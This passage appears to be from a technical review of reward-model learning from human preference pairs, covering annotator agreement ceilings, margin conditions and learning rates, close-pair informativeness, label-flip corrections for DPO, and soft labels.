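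Their scoring system agreed with the experts on 60.29% of pairs. Qu and colleagues adjust this for noise in the human labels to get 68.9%, or 82.1% of the ceiling. But their formula assumes the system was predicting one expert's answer, whereas the 60.29% comes from majority labels on pairs with a clear winner. Majority labels contain less noise, so the adjustment should be smaller. In a two-answer version of the same model, the corrected adjustment gives about 62%.

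These agreement rates depend on how similar the responses are as well as on the annotators, so they do not show which project had the best annotators. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the two best reports for each query, because a model learns little about fine distinctions from pairs with an obvious winner. At least three experts then judged each pair. Replacing one of the good reports with a bad one would probably have raised both the agreement rate and the ceiling, even with the same experts and instructions.

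### Reward-model accuracy beside the ceiling

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on human votes from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. The stronger model is proprietary and was trained on more than five million human preferences. The other is publicly available.

| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model | Lowest agreement rate that allows the proprietary model's score |
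|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% | 78% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% | 59% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% | 62% |

Li and colleagues do not report how often people agreed on these pairs, so we can't calculate the ceilings. But a model's accuracy on new labels can't exceed the ceiling, except by chance, so each score is an approximate lower bound on it. The last column uses the upper-bound formula in reverse to give the lowest agreement rate consistent with each score. For example, an accuracy of 87.5% on mathematics is possible only if two voters would agree on at least 78% of those pairs.

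The public model is therefore well below the ceiling in at least three domains. In coding, the proprietary model scores about 17 points higher on the same pairs. It is unknown how far the proprietary model is from the ceiling. Its 71.5% on expert knowledge could be close to the best possible score if voters often disagreed, or well below it if they rarely did.

Small samples add further uncertainty. With 120 pairs, a measured accuracy of 87.5% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 82% to 93%. The higher score on mathematics may also reflect easier labels, since voters are more likely to agree when an answer is plainly right or wrong.

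Li and colleagues also report that their system for ranking models agrees with 68% to 81% of Arena comparisons. The labels for these comparisons come from the proprietary reward model's scores, not from voters. A reward model always gives the same score to the same response, so the highest possible agreement is 100%, and human disagreement can't explain the remaining errors.

### When a score exceeds the ceiling

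A score above the annotators' agreement rate isn't suspicious, because that rate is only the lower bound on the best possible accuracy. A score above the upper bound needs an explanation, and the first one to check is a small sample. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% between people and up to 90.33% between a person and a language model. The second figure exceeds 88.7%, the highest accuracy possible when the agreement rate is 80%. But with 300 samples, the true agreement rate could easily be 82%, which raises the limit to 90%. The 90.33% is also the highest of several comparisons, and some individuals may be easier to predict than a randomly chosen person. The figures therefore don't establish that the language model did anything unusual.

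The score and the ceiling may also refer to different labels. At η = 0.7, an accuracy of 80% is impossible in the long run for single votes but unremarkable for majorities of five. A score can also exceed the ceiling if the ceiling comes from harder pairs or a different group of annotators, or if the model has information about the judge that the ceiling doesn't account for.

Zhu and colleagues say that any accuracy above 78% on TASTE is suspect and probably means leakage or the wrong labels. This threshold is slightly too strict for predicting the majority vote of five designers, where an ideal predictor might reach 81%. It is too lenient for predicting a single designer's choice, where anything clearly above 69% should already be suspect.

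The ceiling estimate may also be wrong. Raw majority shares make it too high, which can hide a problem. Leave-one-out estimates and some corrections for small panels make it too low, which can suggest a problem that doesn't exist. In Inoshita's study, the classifier appeared to beat the floor slightly under some estimators. Inoshita treats such results as a warning that the estimate is off, the test labels have leaked, or the two calculations use different labels, and never as evidence of superhuman performance.

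New votes on the same pairs can reveal leakage, where the model has seen the test labels during training. A model that memorised one vote per pair would score 100% on those votes and drop to the agreement rate on new ones, while a model that learned which response most people prefer would score about the same on both.

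## How close calls change the amount of data needed

A reward model that scores below its ceiling may only need more training data. How much more depends largely on how many pairs have a preference probability η close to one half. On such a pair, a small error in the estimated η can reverse the ranking, although the reversal adds only |2η − 1| to the error rate on that pair.

The table shows how these two effects combine, assuming that a model's information about a pair is equivalent to 100 or 400 independent votes and that the model ranks the response with more votes first.

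| η | Chance of a reversed ranking after 100 votes | Average excess error after 100 votes | Average excess error after 400 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 42% | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.52 | 34% | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.54 | 21% | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.60 | 2% | 0.4 points | almost 0 |
| 0.70 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

After 100 votes per pair, excess error is largest for pairs with an η of about 0.54. Closer pairs are misranked more often, but each mistake adds less error, and clearer pairs are rarely misranked. After 400 votes, the excess error peaks at an η of about 0.52 and is half as large. In general, after n votes, the peak is about 0.17/√n and occurs when η is about 0.4/√n away from 0.5. The effect on a whole dataset depends on how many of its pairs are that close, so statisticians prove their results under conditions on how common close pairs are.

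### Two conditions on the margin

The hard condition rules out close pairs altogether. For some fixed t₀ above zero, every pair must satisfy

|η − 1/2| ≥ t₀.

The graded condition, which statisticians call Tsybakov noise, allows close pairs but limits how common they are:

P( |η − 1/2| ≤ t ) ≤ C t^(α/(1−α)).

Here C is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the condition excludes nothing, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the hard condition. If η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of pairs with η within t of one half is 2t, which corresponds to α = 1/2.

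Papers define the exponent α differently. Luo and colleagues use the form above, while Audibert and Tsybakov write t^α, so their α = 1 corresponds to α = 1/2 here. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis use α for a different condition.

A rough argument explains the learning rates. Let p be the share of pairs on which a given rule disagrees with the optimal rule. The two rules' measured error rates on n labelled pairs can differ only because of the pairs on which they disagree, so chance shifts the difference by about √(p/n). Training can therefore select the worse rule if its excess error is below roughly √(p/n).

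With no condition, p can be large even when the excess error is tiny, because the disagreements may all concern close pairs. The excess error then shrinks only as 1/√n. Under the hard condition, each disagreement raises the error probability on that pair by at least 2t₀, so p is at most the excess error divided by 2t₀. Substituting this bound gives an excess error of about 1/(2t₀n). Under the graded condition, p is at most a constant times the excess error to the power α, so the excess error shrinks as n^(−1/(2−α)).

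| Condition | α | Excess error shrinks as | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| η spread evenly | 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | about 32 times as much |
| Hard condition | 1 | n^(−1) | 10 times as much |

The exact results also depend on how flexible the ranking rules are. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) has the same exponent for ordinary two-way classification, in which each labelled pair would count as one example. Apart from constants, the bound is

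( (V + log(1/δ)) / n )^(1/(2−α)),

where V measures the flexibility of the class of rules and δ is the probability that the bound fails. These are guarantees for the worst case. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the scores depend on only a few numbers, learning can be faster, because every label improves the estimates of the same numbers.

### Comparing every item with every other

Clémençon and colleagues obtained the exponent 1/(2−α) for ranking under what looks like a much milder condition. In their main example, each item has its own "good" or "bad" label, and g(x) is the probability that item x is good. They require that, for every x,

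E[ |g(x) − g(x′)|^(−α) ] ≤ c,

where the average runs over a randomly drawn second item x′. The average becomes large only if many items have nearly the same g as x. When the values of g are spread out without sharp peaks, the condition holds for every α below 1, so the rate comes as close to 1/n as one likes, with a constant that grows along the way.

For independently drawn pairs from the same population, the rate in the table would be n^(−2/3). The rates differ because n counts items in this result, and the method compares every item with every other, so a thousand labelled items give 499,500 pairs. An item that is hard to tell from a few others is easy to tell from the rest, and averaging over all its comparisons removes much of the noise. Clémençon and colleagues point out that the same argument applied to independent pairs would need a restrictive condition: every two items must differ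 in g by at least a fixed amount.

Preference datasets are more like the independent pairs, because annotators compare two responses instead of labeling each one separately, and most prompts have only a few responses. We therefore can't assume the near-1/n rate holds for a reward model just because its pairs have a good spread of preference probabilities.

The bound also includes twice the excess error of the best rule in the class, which more data does not reduce. If the class contains only scoring functions and the preferences contain cycles, this term stays above zero.

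### From reward errors to bad choices

Luo and colleagues ask how much true reward a system loses by choosing the response with the highest estimated score. Their graded condition covers only comparisons between the best response to a prompt and each of the others. They prove that

lost reward ≤ constant × (squared reward error)^(1/(3−2α)),

where the squared reward error adds up the errors on all responses to a prompt and averages over prompts. Without the condition the exponent is 1/3, and as α approaches 1 it approaches 1. A squared error of 0.01 gives 0.22 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, before multiplying by the constants.

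This comparison exaggerates the benefit of clear preferences, because the exponent of 1/3 is lower than it needs to be. If a model picks response b although a is better, it must have scored b at least as high as a, so the true gap is at most the sum of the two estimation errors. This gives an exponent of 1/2 with no condition on the margin. Treating small and large gaps separately improves it to 1/(2−α) under the graded condition, the same exponent as before. Clear preferences therefore raise the exponent from 1/2 to 1, not from 1/3 to 1 as the published bounds suggest.

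The guarantee also assumes that the set of possible responses is fixed and finite, that the true reward is bounded and changes smoothly with the input, and that the data include enough comparisons of every response. Even under these assumptions, with ten input variables and a reward with two derivatives, halving the bound takes about two million times as much data without the condition, 16,384 times as much at α = 1/2, and 128 times as much as α approaches 1. The inputs to a language model have thousands of dimensions, so these figures cannot guide a labelling budget.

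In a simulation with two possible responses, Luo and colleagues replaced the preference probabilities of between 10% and 80% of the training pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. The more pairs they changed, the more reward the trained network lost on clean test data. They suggest that projects may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. However, the new probabilities were unrelated to the true rewards, so about half of them favoured the worse response. In real close calls, the probabilities would usually favour the better response slightly. Luo and colleagues also didn't test whether removing the altered pairs worked better than keeping them.

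### A case where no reasonable amount of data is enough

Under some definitions of success, close pairs can make learning practically impossible. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) studied scoring functions that are weighted sums of known features. The learner receives randomly drawn pairs and cannot choose them. Without noise, it needs a number of labels roughly proportional to the number of features. With the usual kinds of noise, including Bradley–Terry, no sample size that grows polynomially with the desired precision is enough for every distribution of pairs.

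The proof uses a dataset that repeats the same nearly even pair. To get the error below 10%, the learner has to rank this pair correctly, but the pair's margin is e^(−10), or about 0.000045. At that margin, finding the majority preference with 95% confidence would take hundreds of millions of labels.

This result depends on counting every reversed pair as a full error, however close the pair is. Getting the pair wrong would raise the excess error used here by only 0.009 percentage points. The theorem is a good reason not to promise that a reward model will recover the true order of every pair, but it does not show that the model will predict people's choices badly.

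Ge and colleagues recover a positive result by adding the graded condition and requiring the pairs to be well spread out, so they cannot cluster near the boundary between "a is better" and "b is better". They also show that a learner that chooses which pairs to ask about can estimate the weights themselves efficiently, even with noisy answers. A passive learner may fail at this even without noise, because the pairs it receives may give no information about how much some features matter.

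### High flip rates on well-separated data

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, come to a much more optimistic conclusion. Their learner can tolerate a flip rate close to one half. With N examples, their guarantee covers flip rates up to

1/2 − constant × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N),

where γ measures how tightly the examples cluster. Within this range, the error against the clean labels stays close to zero.

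Their setting satisfies the hard condition because every pair has the same margin. If everybody prefers the same response in a pair and a share ε of labels are flipped at random, the recorded η is 1 − ε or ε, so the margin is 1/2 − ε. The sample size needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). Compared with no flips, a flip rate of 25% multiplies this requirement by 4, a rate of 40% by 25 and a rate of 45% by 100.

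The examples are also unusually easy to pool. Im and Li assume two groups of prompts whose embeddings (the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them) cluster around two well-separated directions. All prompts in a group have the same token as their right answer, and that token differs between the groups. Thousands of noisy labels therefore work almost like thousands of votes on a single question. The noise has to be random, too. If annotators systematically prefer longer answers, for example, the model learns that preference more accurately from more labels.

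Im and Li checked the clustering by measuring how the language model Llama-3.1-8B embeds statements associated with various behaviours. The cosine similarity between an embedding and the mean of its group averaged 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This supports the assumption of tight clusters, but the figure would also be high if both groups pointed the same way, so separation has to be measured separately. It varied between behaviours. When Im and Li flipped some labels and fine-tuned the model, accuracy held up to higher flip rates on a well-separated behaviour than on a less separated one, "desire to remove safety precautions". They chose these datasets because the labels were fairly clean to begin with. Anthropic's better-known helpfulness and harmlessness data already contain an estimated 25% to 30% noise, much of which may be disagreement.

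### How comparisons connect

Pukdee and colleagues add a second factor, which they call connectivity. (They also use "margin" for the reward gap, where this text uses it for the distance of η from one half.) Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the scores of the responses in the test. Take any two candidate scoring functions and let v be the difference between them. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

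E[ (v(a) − v(b))² over compared pairs ] / ( variance of v over test responses ).

If it is low, two scoring functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still give very different scores to the test responses.

Suppose four responses, a to d, each have their own adjustable score. If we compare only a with b and c with d, adding 10 to the scores of both c and d changes no prediction on the training pairs. Connectivity is then zero, and nobody can tell from the data whether a is better than c. Comparing the responses in a chain, a with b, b with c and c with d, raises connectivity to 0.78. Comparing all six pairs equally often raises it to 2.67. A neural network can also connect pairs through features they share, so comparisons for one prompt may help it score answers to another.

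The two factors appear together in a bound on accuracy, here meaning agreement with the target's own order:

accuracy ≥ P(reward gap ≥ k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity).

The bound holds for any k above zero, so we can use the k that makes it highest. The complexity term falls as the dataset grows. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5, 70% have a gap of at least 1, and the constant times complexity divided by connectivity is 0.02. The bound is then 82% for k = 0.5 and 68% for k = 1. Halving the connectivity lowers the bound for k = 0.5 to 74%, which is still the higher of the two.

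Pukdee and colleagues tested how reward gaps affect learning, using artificial data with 16 items. They trained a small network on comparisons generated from one set of scores. Then they kept the order of the items but spaced the scores evenly, so that the smallest gap was 0.125, and trained again. Accuracy was higher with the evenly spaced scores, mainly on the pairs that had originally been closest, and the difference narrowed as the dataset grew. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.125 corresponds to an η of only 0.53, so even a small increase in the closest gaps made the order easier to learn.

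In another experiment, choosing training pairs to maximise connectivity improved accuracy when the reward gaps were large but not when they were small, because better connections between pairs couldn't make up for labels that were almost random.

They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and responses.

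| Training data | Average learned reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the first two datasets despite its smaller gaps, which fits the idea that its comparisons cover more of what matters in the test. But four datasets are too few to separate the two factors reliably. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. UltraFeedback may have done best simply because it is the only dataset tested on its own kind of data. The test labels came from another reward model, so human disagreement did not limit these scores.

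### What a close pair can teach

So far, close pairs have only been a nuisance. They look much more useful when the aim is to measure the size of a reward gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the Fisher information that one label carries about the gap is

η(1 − η).

The curvature of the log loss, η(1 − η), determines how precisely we can estimate the gap from labels. With n labels on a pair, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(nη(1 − η)).

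| η | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | about 480 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | about 1,100 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | about 10,100 |

Labels near 50/50 are therefore the least predictable and also the most informative about the gap. If about 99% of people prefer a, the next label will almost certainly be a whether the true gap is 4 or 5, so it reveals little about the gap's size. Near a gap of zero, a small change in the gap noticeably changes how people vote. The bound on the reward error from Luo and colleagues also has the smallest value of η(1 − η) in its denominator, so it gets worse when the data include very large gaps.

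A precise estimate of the gap between two answers' scores helps a reward model score other pairs. Suppose the model adds points for simplicity and for scientific exactness. If readers split evenly between a simple answer about the sky and an exact one, the model learns that the first answer's extra simplicity is worth as much as the second's extra exactness, and it can apply that trade-off to answers about earthquakes. If 99% of readers prefer the simple answer, the model learns that the extra simplicity is worth more, but very little about how much more.

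A close pair helps estimate a model's feature weights only if its responses differ in at least one of those features. Two nearly identical answers also split readers evenly, but they provide almost no information about the weights. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the information a pair provides about the weights is η(1 − η) multiplied by the products of the feature differences, which are close to zero for near-duplicates.

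The reason a pair is close also matters. Earlier, a reward gap of 0.85 gave an η of 0.70 with a noise scale of 1, and an η of about 0.60 with a noise scale of 2. In reward units, the information per label is η(1 − η) divided by the square of the noise scale, which falls from 0.21 to 0.06 even though η is closer to one half. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proves a related limit for training on a fixed number of compared pairs, which depends on the noise scale relative to the spread of the true rewards. Labels therefore provide little information about the rewards when a pair is close because annotators are confused or inattentive.

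Random flips remove more information from labels on clear pairs than from labels on close ones. A flip rate of 10% reduces the information in a label by 36% at η = 0.5 and by 61% at η = 0.9. The loss is larger on a clear pair because the few votes for the less popular response carry most of the information about the gap, and flips obscure them by adding false votes for that response.

### Choosing pairs and dropping them

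The theory suggests choosing pairs by how much their labels would improve the estimates of the scores. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) represent each possible question by the feature differences between its answers, then pick the mix of questions that covers all directions of difference as well as possible. They can pick this mix before collecting any labels. Choosing questions at random can work badly when only one in a thousand involves some important feature, because nearly all the labels then go to the other 999.

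An optimal mix needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, where d is the number of features, even when there are millions to choose from. With ten features, that is 55 questions, asked repeatedly. But answers with similar rewards are still hard to rank. When people rate the answers, Mukherjee and colleagues bound the probability of reversing a pair by a multiple of e^(−Δ²n/4d), where Δ is the reward gap and n is the number of labels. Halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed for the same bound.

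The best selection method may also depend on the size of the budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compared several methods and found that one based on voting rules produced better rankings than random pairs when the budget was practically unlimited. Swiss InfoGain, which selects comparisons for the information they are expected to add, was the better choice on a tight budget. These results mainly concern ranking a given set of items, whereas a reward model also has to score text that nobody has compared.

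Most recent projects that filter pairs instead discard the close ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that pairs with small gaps are common and harmful, and that filtering improves results across models and benchmarks. But its filters also check prompt quality and remove pairs in which a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one, so the improvement could come from any of these filters. The reward-model filter is risky for contested pairs because it deletes the labels of readers who disagree with the reward model, which makes the remaining labels look unanimous.

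Strict filtering also discards a lot of data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required difference in quality scores from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. At the stricter thresholds, 35% to 38% of winning responses came from a stronger "teacher" model, up from about 30%. The experiment had no run without a filter, so it can't show whether filtering was better than training on all pairs, but the paper cites earlier work by Rosset and colleagues in which it was.

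The training method may matter as much as the choice of pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that close pairs can destabilise DPO and similar methods but still help when the model learns to imitate the winning response. Its method, MixDPO, starts with easy pairs and uses imitation for the close ones, and it did better than DPO on three benchmarks judged by language models. This is evidence for keeping close pairs, but it doesn't show that their labels are informative. Imitation ignores the losing response, and when two responses are almost equally good, either may be a fine example to copy.

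*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model. But 290,000 pairs curated by people and language models were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. The curation dealt with many kinds of bad data, so we can't attribute the gain to removing close pairs.

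These filters used scores from models or rubrics instead of measuring η. Such scores can be close even when readers strongly prefer one response, and far apart when the scorer is wrong. A fair test would need to collect several human votes on each pair and compare training sets of equal size with and without the pairs whose votes were nearly even.

### More votes or more pairs

Asking several people about the same pair leaves fewer labels for new pairs. With 12,000 labels, a project can ask one person about each of 12,000 pairs or three people about each of 4,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and with pairs drawn at random, both plans provide the same information on average. The first plan covers more kinds of difference between responses, so it is less likely to leave some feature untested and is normally better for training a scoring function.

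Votes on a new pair can even improve the estimate for an old one, as extra votes on the old pair would. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) considers K responses, with n votes on every possible pair. A scoring function combines all K − 1 comparisons that involve a given response, while a more general model that treats each pair separately uses only the n votes on that pair. If the scoring function is the right model, its error bound is smaller by a factor of about √K. With 16 responses, the bound is about 4 times smaller, and the more general model would need about 16 times as many votes to match it.

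Projects that collect several votes often keep only the majority label. With three votes, this discards 25% of the information about the gap at η = 0.5, 34% at η = 0.7 and 68% at η = 0.9. Recording all three votes, or the share for each side, avoids this loss.

Another way to use a labeling budget is to put more effort into each comparison. For pairs made by picking the best of N responses, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce, because this widens the learned gaps. When labels are easy to get, for instance from a language model, it recommends a smaller N and more comparisons. The paper states that finding the best of N takes at most log₂ N pairwise comparisons, or three for N = 8. But three is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament with eight candidates, and the tournament takes seven comparisons, so a larger N may save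 less human work than the paper suggests.

Repeated votes are still necessary to estimate η itself, for example to calculate the ceiling or find out where readers are divided. A few hundred test pairs with several votes each can be enough, which leaves most of the labelling budget for new training pairs.

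## What training losses recover from noisy labels

With unlimited labels, a reward model still might not learn the preference probabilities, or even the best order, because what it learns also depends on its training loss and on which probabilities it can represent.

Nearly all projects use log loss. If a model gives response a a probability p of winning, its average loss over many labels on the pair is

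−η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p).

For the two answers about the sky, where η is 0.7, the average loss is 0.69 if the model predicts 0.5, 0.61 if it predicts 0.7 and 0.76 if it predicts 0.9. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is always at p = η. Overstating the majority's share raises the average loss because each minority label then adds a very large loss.

Pukdee and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a whole dataset. Apart from a constant, the log loss of a Bradley–Terry model is proportional to the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between η and the model's probability, weighted by how often each pair appears. The divergence is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. So if some scoring function in the model class reproduces every η, and training reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, the model recovers η on essentially every pair that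 people compared. The result does not cover other pairs.

If no scoring function fits the preference probabilities exactly, training finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence from them. Its scores may put more pairs in the wrong order than other scores would.

### A reversed majority with unlimited data

Suppose 55% of readers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Then 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and everybody prefers B to C. The majorities contain no cycle, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C put every pair in the order most readers prefer. If the three pairs come up equally often, the error floor is (45% + 45% + 0%)/3 = 30%.

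A Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited labels from these readers puts B first.

| Pair | Actual share | Closest Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 37% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

At the minimum of the log loss, the model's predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. If each pair is compared once, A wins 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 times on average, B wins 0.45 + 1 = 1.45 times, and C wins 0.45 times. When all pairs are equally frequent, more wins always mean a higher score, so the fitted order is B, A, C. Its error is (55% + 45% + 0%)/3 = 33.3%.

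More data would not help, because the best fit puts A below B. Its average log loss is 0.571, while any scores that put A level with B or above it have a loss of at least 0.586. A beats B and C only narrowly, so its score would have to be close to both of theirs, but B and C have to be far apart. The best fit is a compromise that places A between them.

Changing how often readers compare each pair can restore the right order. In this example, A comes first if they compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, these frequencies would affect only how quickly the model learned.

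Whether B is a bad choice depends on what the ranking is for. Every reader ranks B first or second, whereas 45% rank A last. But a model that ranks B first is worse at predicting which response the next reader will choose.

### Random flips

Flips raise a separate problem, because the recorded labels then differ from people's judgements. At a flip rate of ε, the earlier formula for the recorded share of labels for a simplifies to

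s = ε + (1 − 2ε)η.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

s − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(η − 1/2).

Random label flips shrink every preference margin by the same factor. As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the noisy preference probability s stays on the same side of one half as the true probability η, so the best ranking decision does not change. At ε = 1/2, the labels contain no information about which response is preferred, and above that they favour the wrong response.

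Given enough data, a model that could learn a separate probability for each pair would reach the right decisions from flipped labels with ordinary log loss, although its probabilities would be too close to one half. With a Bradley–Terry model, flips can also make an exact fit impossible. If η is 0.8 for a over b and 0.8 for b over c, the model requires 0.94 for a over c. With a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded shares are 0.68, 0.68 and 0.76. But two shares of 0.68 would require 0.82 for the third, so no set of scores fits all three.

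### Two corrections in opposite directions

Developers have proposed several ways to correct DPO for flips. Write L(a) = −log p for the ordinary loss when a is the recorded winner, and L(b) = −log(1 − p) for the loss when b is. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, hedges every label. When the recorded winner is a, it uses

(1 − ε) L(a) + ε L(b).

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) relates the conservative loss to a more direct one. If a person prefers a with probability p, and labels are flipped with probability ε, the dataset records a as the winner with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Training could minimise the negative logarithm of this probability, which we can call the flip-aware loss. By Jensen's inequality, the conservative loss is an upper bound on the flip-aware loss.

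Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that would equal the ordinary loss on clean labels once the flips had averaged out. If the person preferred a, the dataset records a with probability 1 − ε and b with probability ε. The corrected losses M(a) and M(b) must therefore satisfy

(1 − ε) M(a) + ε M(b) = L(a),

and the same equation with a and b exchanged. Solving the two equations gives

M(a) = [ (1 − ε) L(a) − ε L(b) ] / (1 − 2ε).

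This is the unbiased loss of robust DPO. It differs from the conservative loss in the minus sign and the division by 1 − 2ε, which change what the model learns. The table shows the probability the model learns under each loss when 70% of recorded labels favour a and the assumed flip rate is 0.2.

| Loss | Learned probability | With s = 0.70 and ε = 0.2 | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | s | 0.70 | 0.85 |
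| Conservative | ε + (1 − 2ε)s | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Unbiased | (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| Flip-aware | (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | 0.83 | 1.61 |

The conservative loss applies the label flips a second time, while the unbiased and flip-aware losses undo them. With unlimited data and sufficient flexibility, models trained with any of the four losses pick the same winners and so have the same ranking error.

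The flip-aware loss is minimized at the same preference probabilities as the ordinary loss on clean labels, but its average value is different, so Chowdhury and colleagues objected that it is biased. The early work on robots and video games accounted for flips in the same way, by allowing for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%.

The losses differ in how strongly each label moves the reward gap towards the recorded winner. For each loss, the strength depends on the probability the model already assigns to that winner.

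| Loss, with ε = 0.2 | Weight if the model gave the recorded winner 10% | Weight if it gave the winner 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Unbiased | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| Flip-aware | 0.21 | 0.07 |

A negative weight narrows the gap. With one label per pair, the conservative loss stops widening the gap once the model's probability for the label reaches 80%. The unbiased loss keeps widening it, because its weight is always above ε/(1 − 2ε), or one third in this example. If the model is flexible enough to memorise the data, the unbiased loss on these pairs has no lower limit. The flip-aware loss gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, since these are likely to be flips.

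Chowdhury and colleagues proved that flips multiply their bound on the estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², as in Im and Li's analysis. Flips also add variance to the unbiased loss. Before the division by 1 − 2ε, this variance is ε(1 − ε) times the square of the reward gap, so pairs with large gaps add the most noise.

In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues reported that their loss, robust DPO, withstood high flip rates better than DPO and conservative DPO, on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported less favourable results. The researchers flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, gave robust DPO the true flip rate, and used a language model to judge how often the trained models' responses beat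 reference responses. On both datasets and at every flip rate, robust DPO's win rate was within half a percentage point of plain DPO's, while conservative DPO's was up to 1.6 points worse.

### When the correction removes a real minority

The unbiased loss requires a flip rate, and the wrong rate distorts the learned probability. Suppose 70% of the labels favour the short answer about the sky, and all the labels are accurate. The true flip rate is then zero, and η is 0.70. Assuming a rate of 0.2 raises the learned probability to 0.83. Assuming 0.3 raises it to (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1, so the model predicts that nobody prefers the long answer, even though three in ten readers do. At 0.35 the formula gives more than 1, and the average loss falls without limit as the reward gap grows.

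The recorded labels on this pair can't tell us which assumption is right.

Repeated votes at least limit how high the flip rate can be. A uniform rate ε shrinks every preference margin by the factor 1 − 2ε, so from the agreement rate A we get

ε ≤ (1 − √(2A − 1))/2.

InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which allows a flip rate of at most 16.4%. The rate would be that high only if every pair had a unanimous preference and flips caused all the disagreement.

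The most one-sided pairs often give a tighter limit on the flip rate ε, because no response's recorded share of votes can exceed 1 − ε in the long run. In HelpSteer3, when all the other annotators favoured the same response, the held-out annotator disagreed in less than 2% of votes. A uniform flip rate of 10% or 20% would produce more disagreement than that, unless someone had already removed dissenting votes.

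Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory. In practice, they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. But if the held-out labels contain the same flips, log loss is lowest when the model predicts the share of recorded labels favouring each response, so cross-validation tends to select a flip rate of zero. Ranking accuracy helps little, because every assumed rate below one half leads to the same winner on a given pair. Choosing how much to correct therefore requires some cleaner labels or repeated votes.

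### Soft labels

Where a project does have several votes per pair, it can train on the vote share directly. If seven out of ten annotators choose a, the soft label is 0.7, and the loss is

0.7 L(a) + 0.3 L(b).

When ten votes split 7 to 3, the log loss on a soft label of 0.7 equals the average log loss over the ten separate votes. Soft labels therefore lead to the same probabilities as keeping every vote, and they don't require an assumed flip rate. They improve on keeping only the majority label, which discards the three dissenting votes. If some of the votes are flipped, the model learns s, the share of votes with those flips included.

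*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead uses soft labels to scale the reward gap inside the ordinary DPO loss. Its method, GDPO, multiplies the gap by 2q − 1, where q is the soft label of the majority's choice. A unanimous pair keeps its full gap, a pair with q = 0.7 has its gap multiplied by 0.4, and an evenly split pair has no effect on training.

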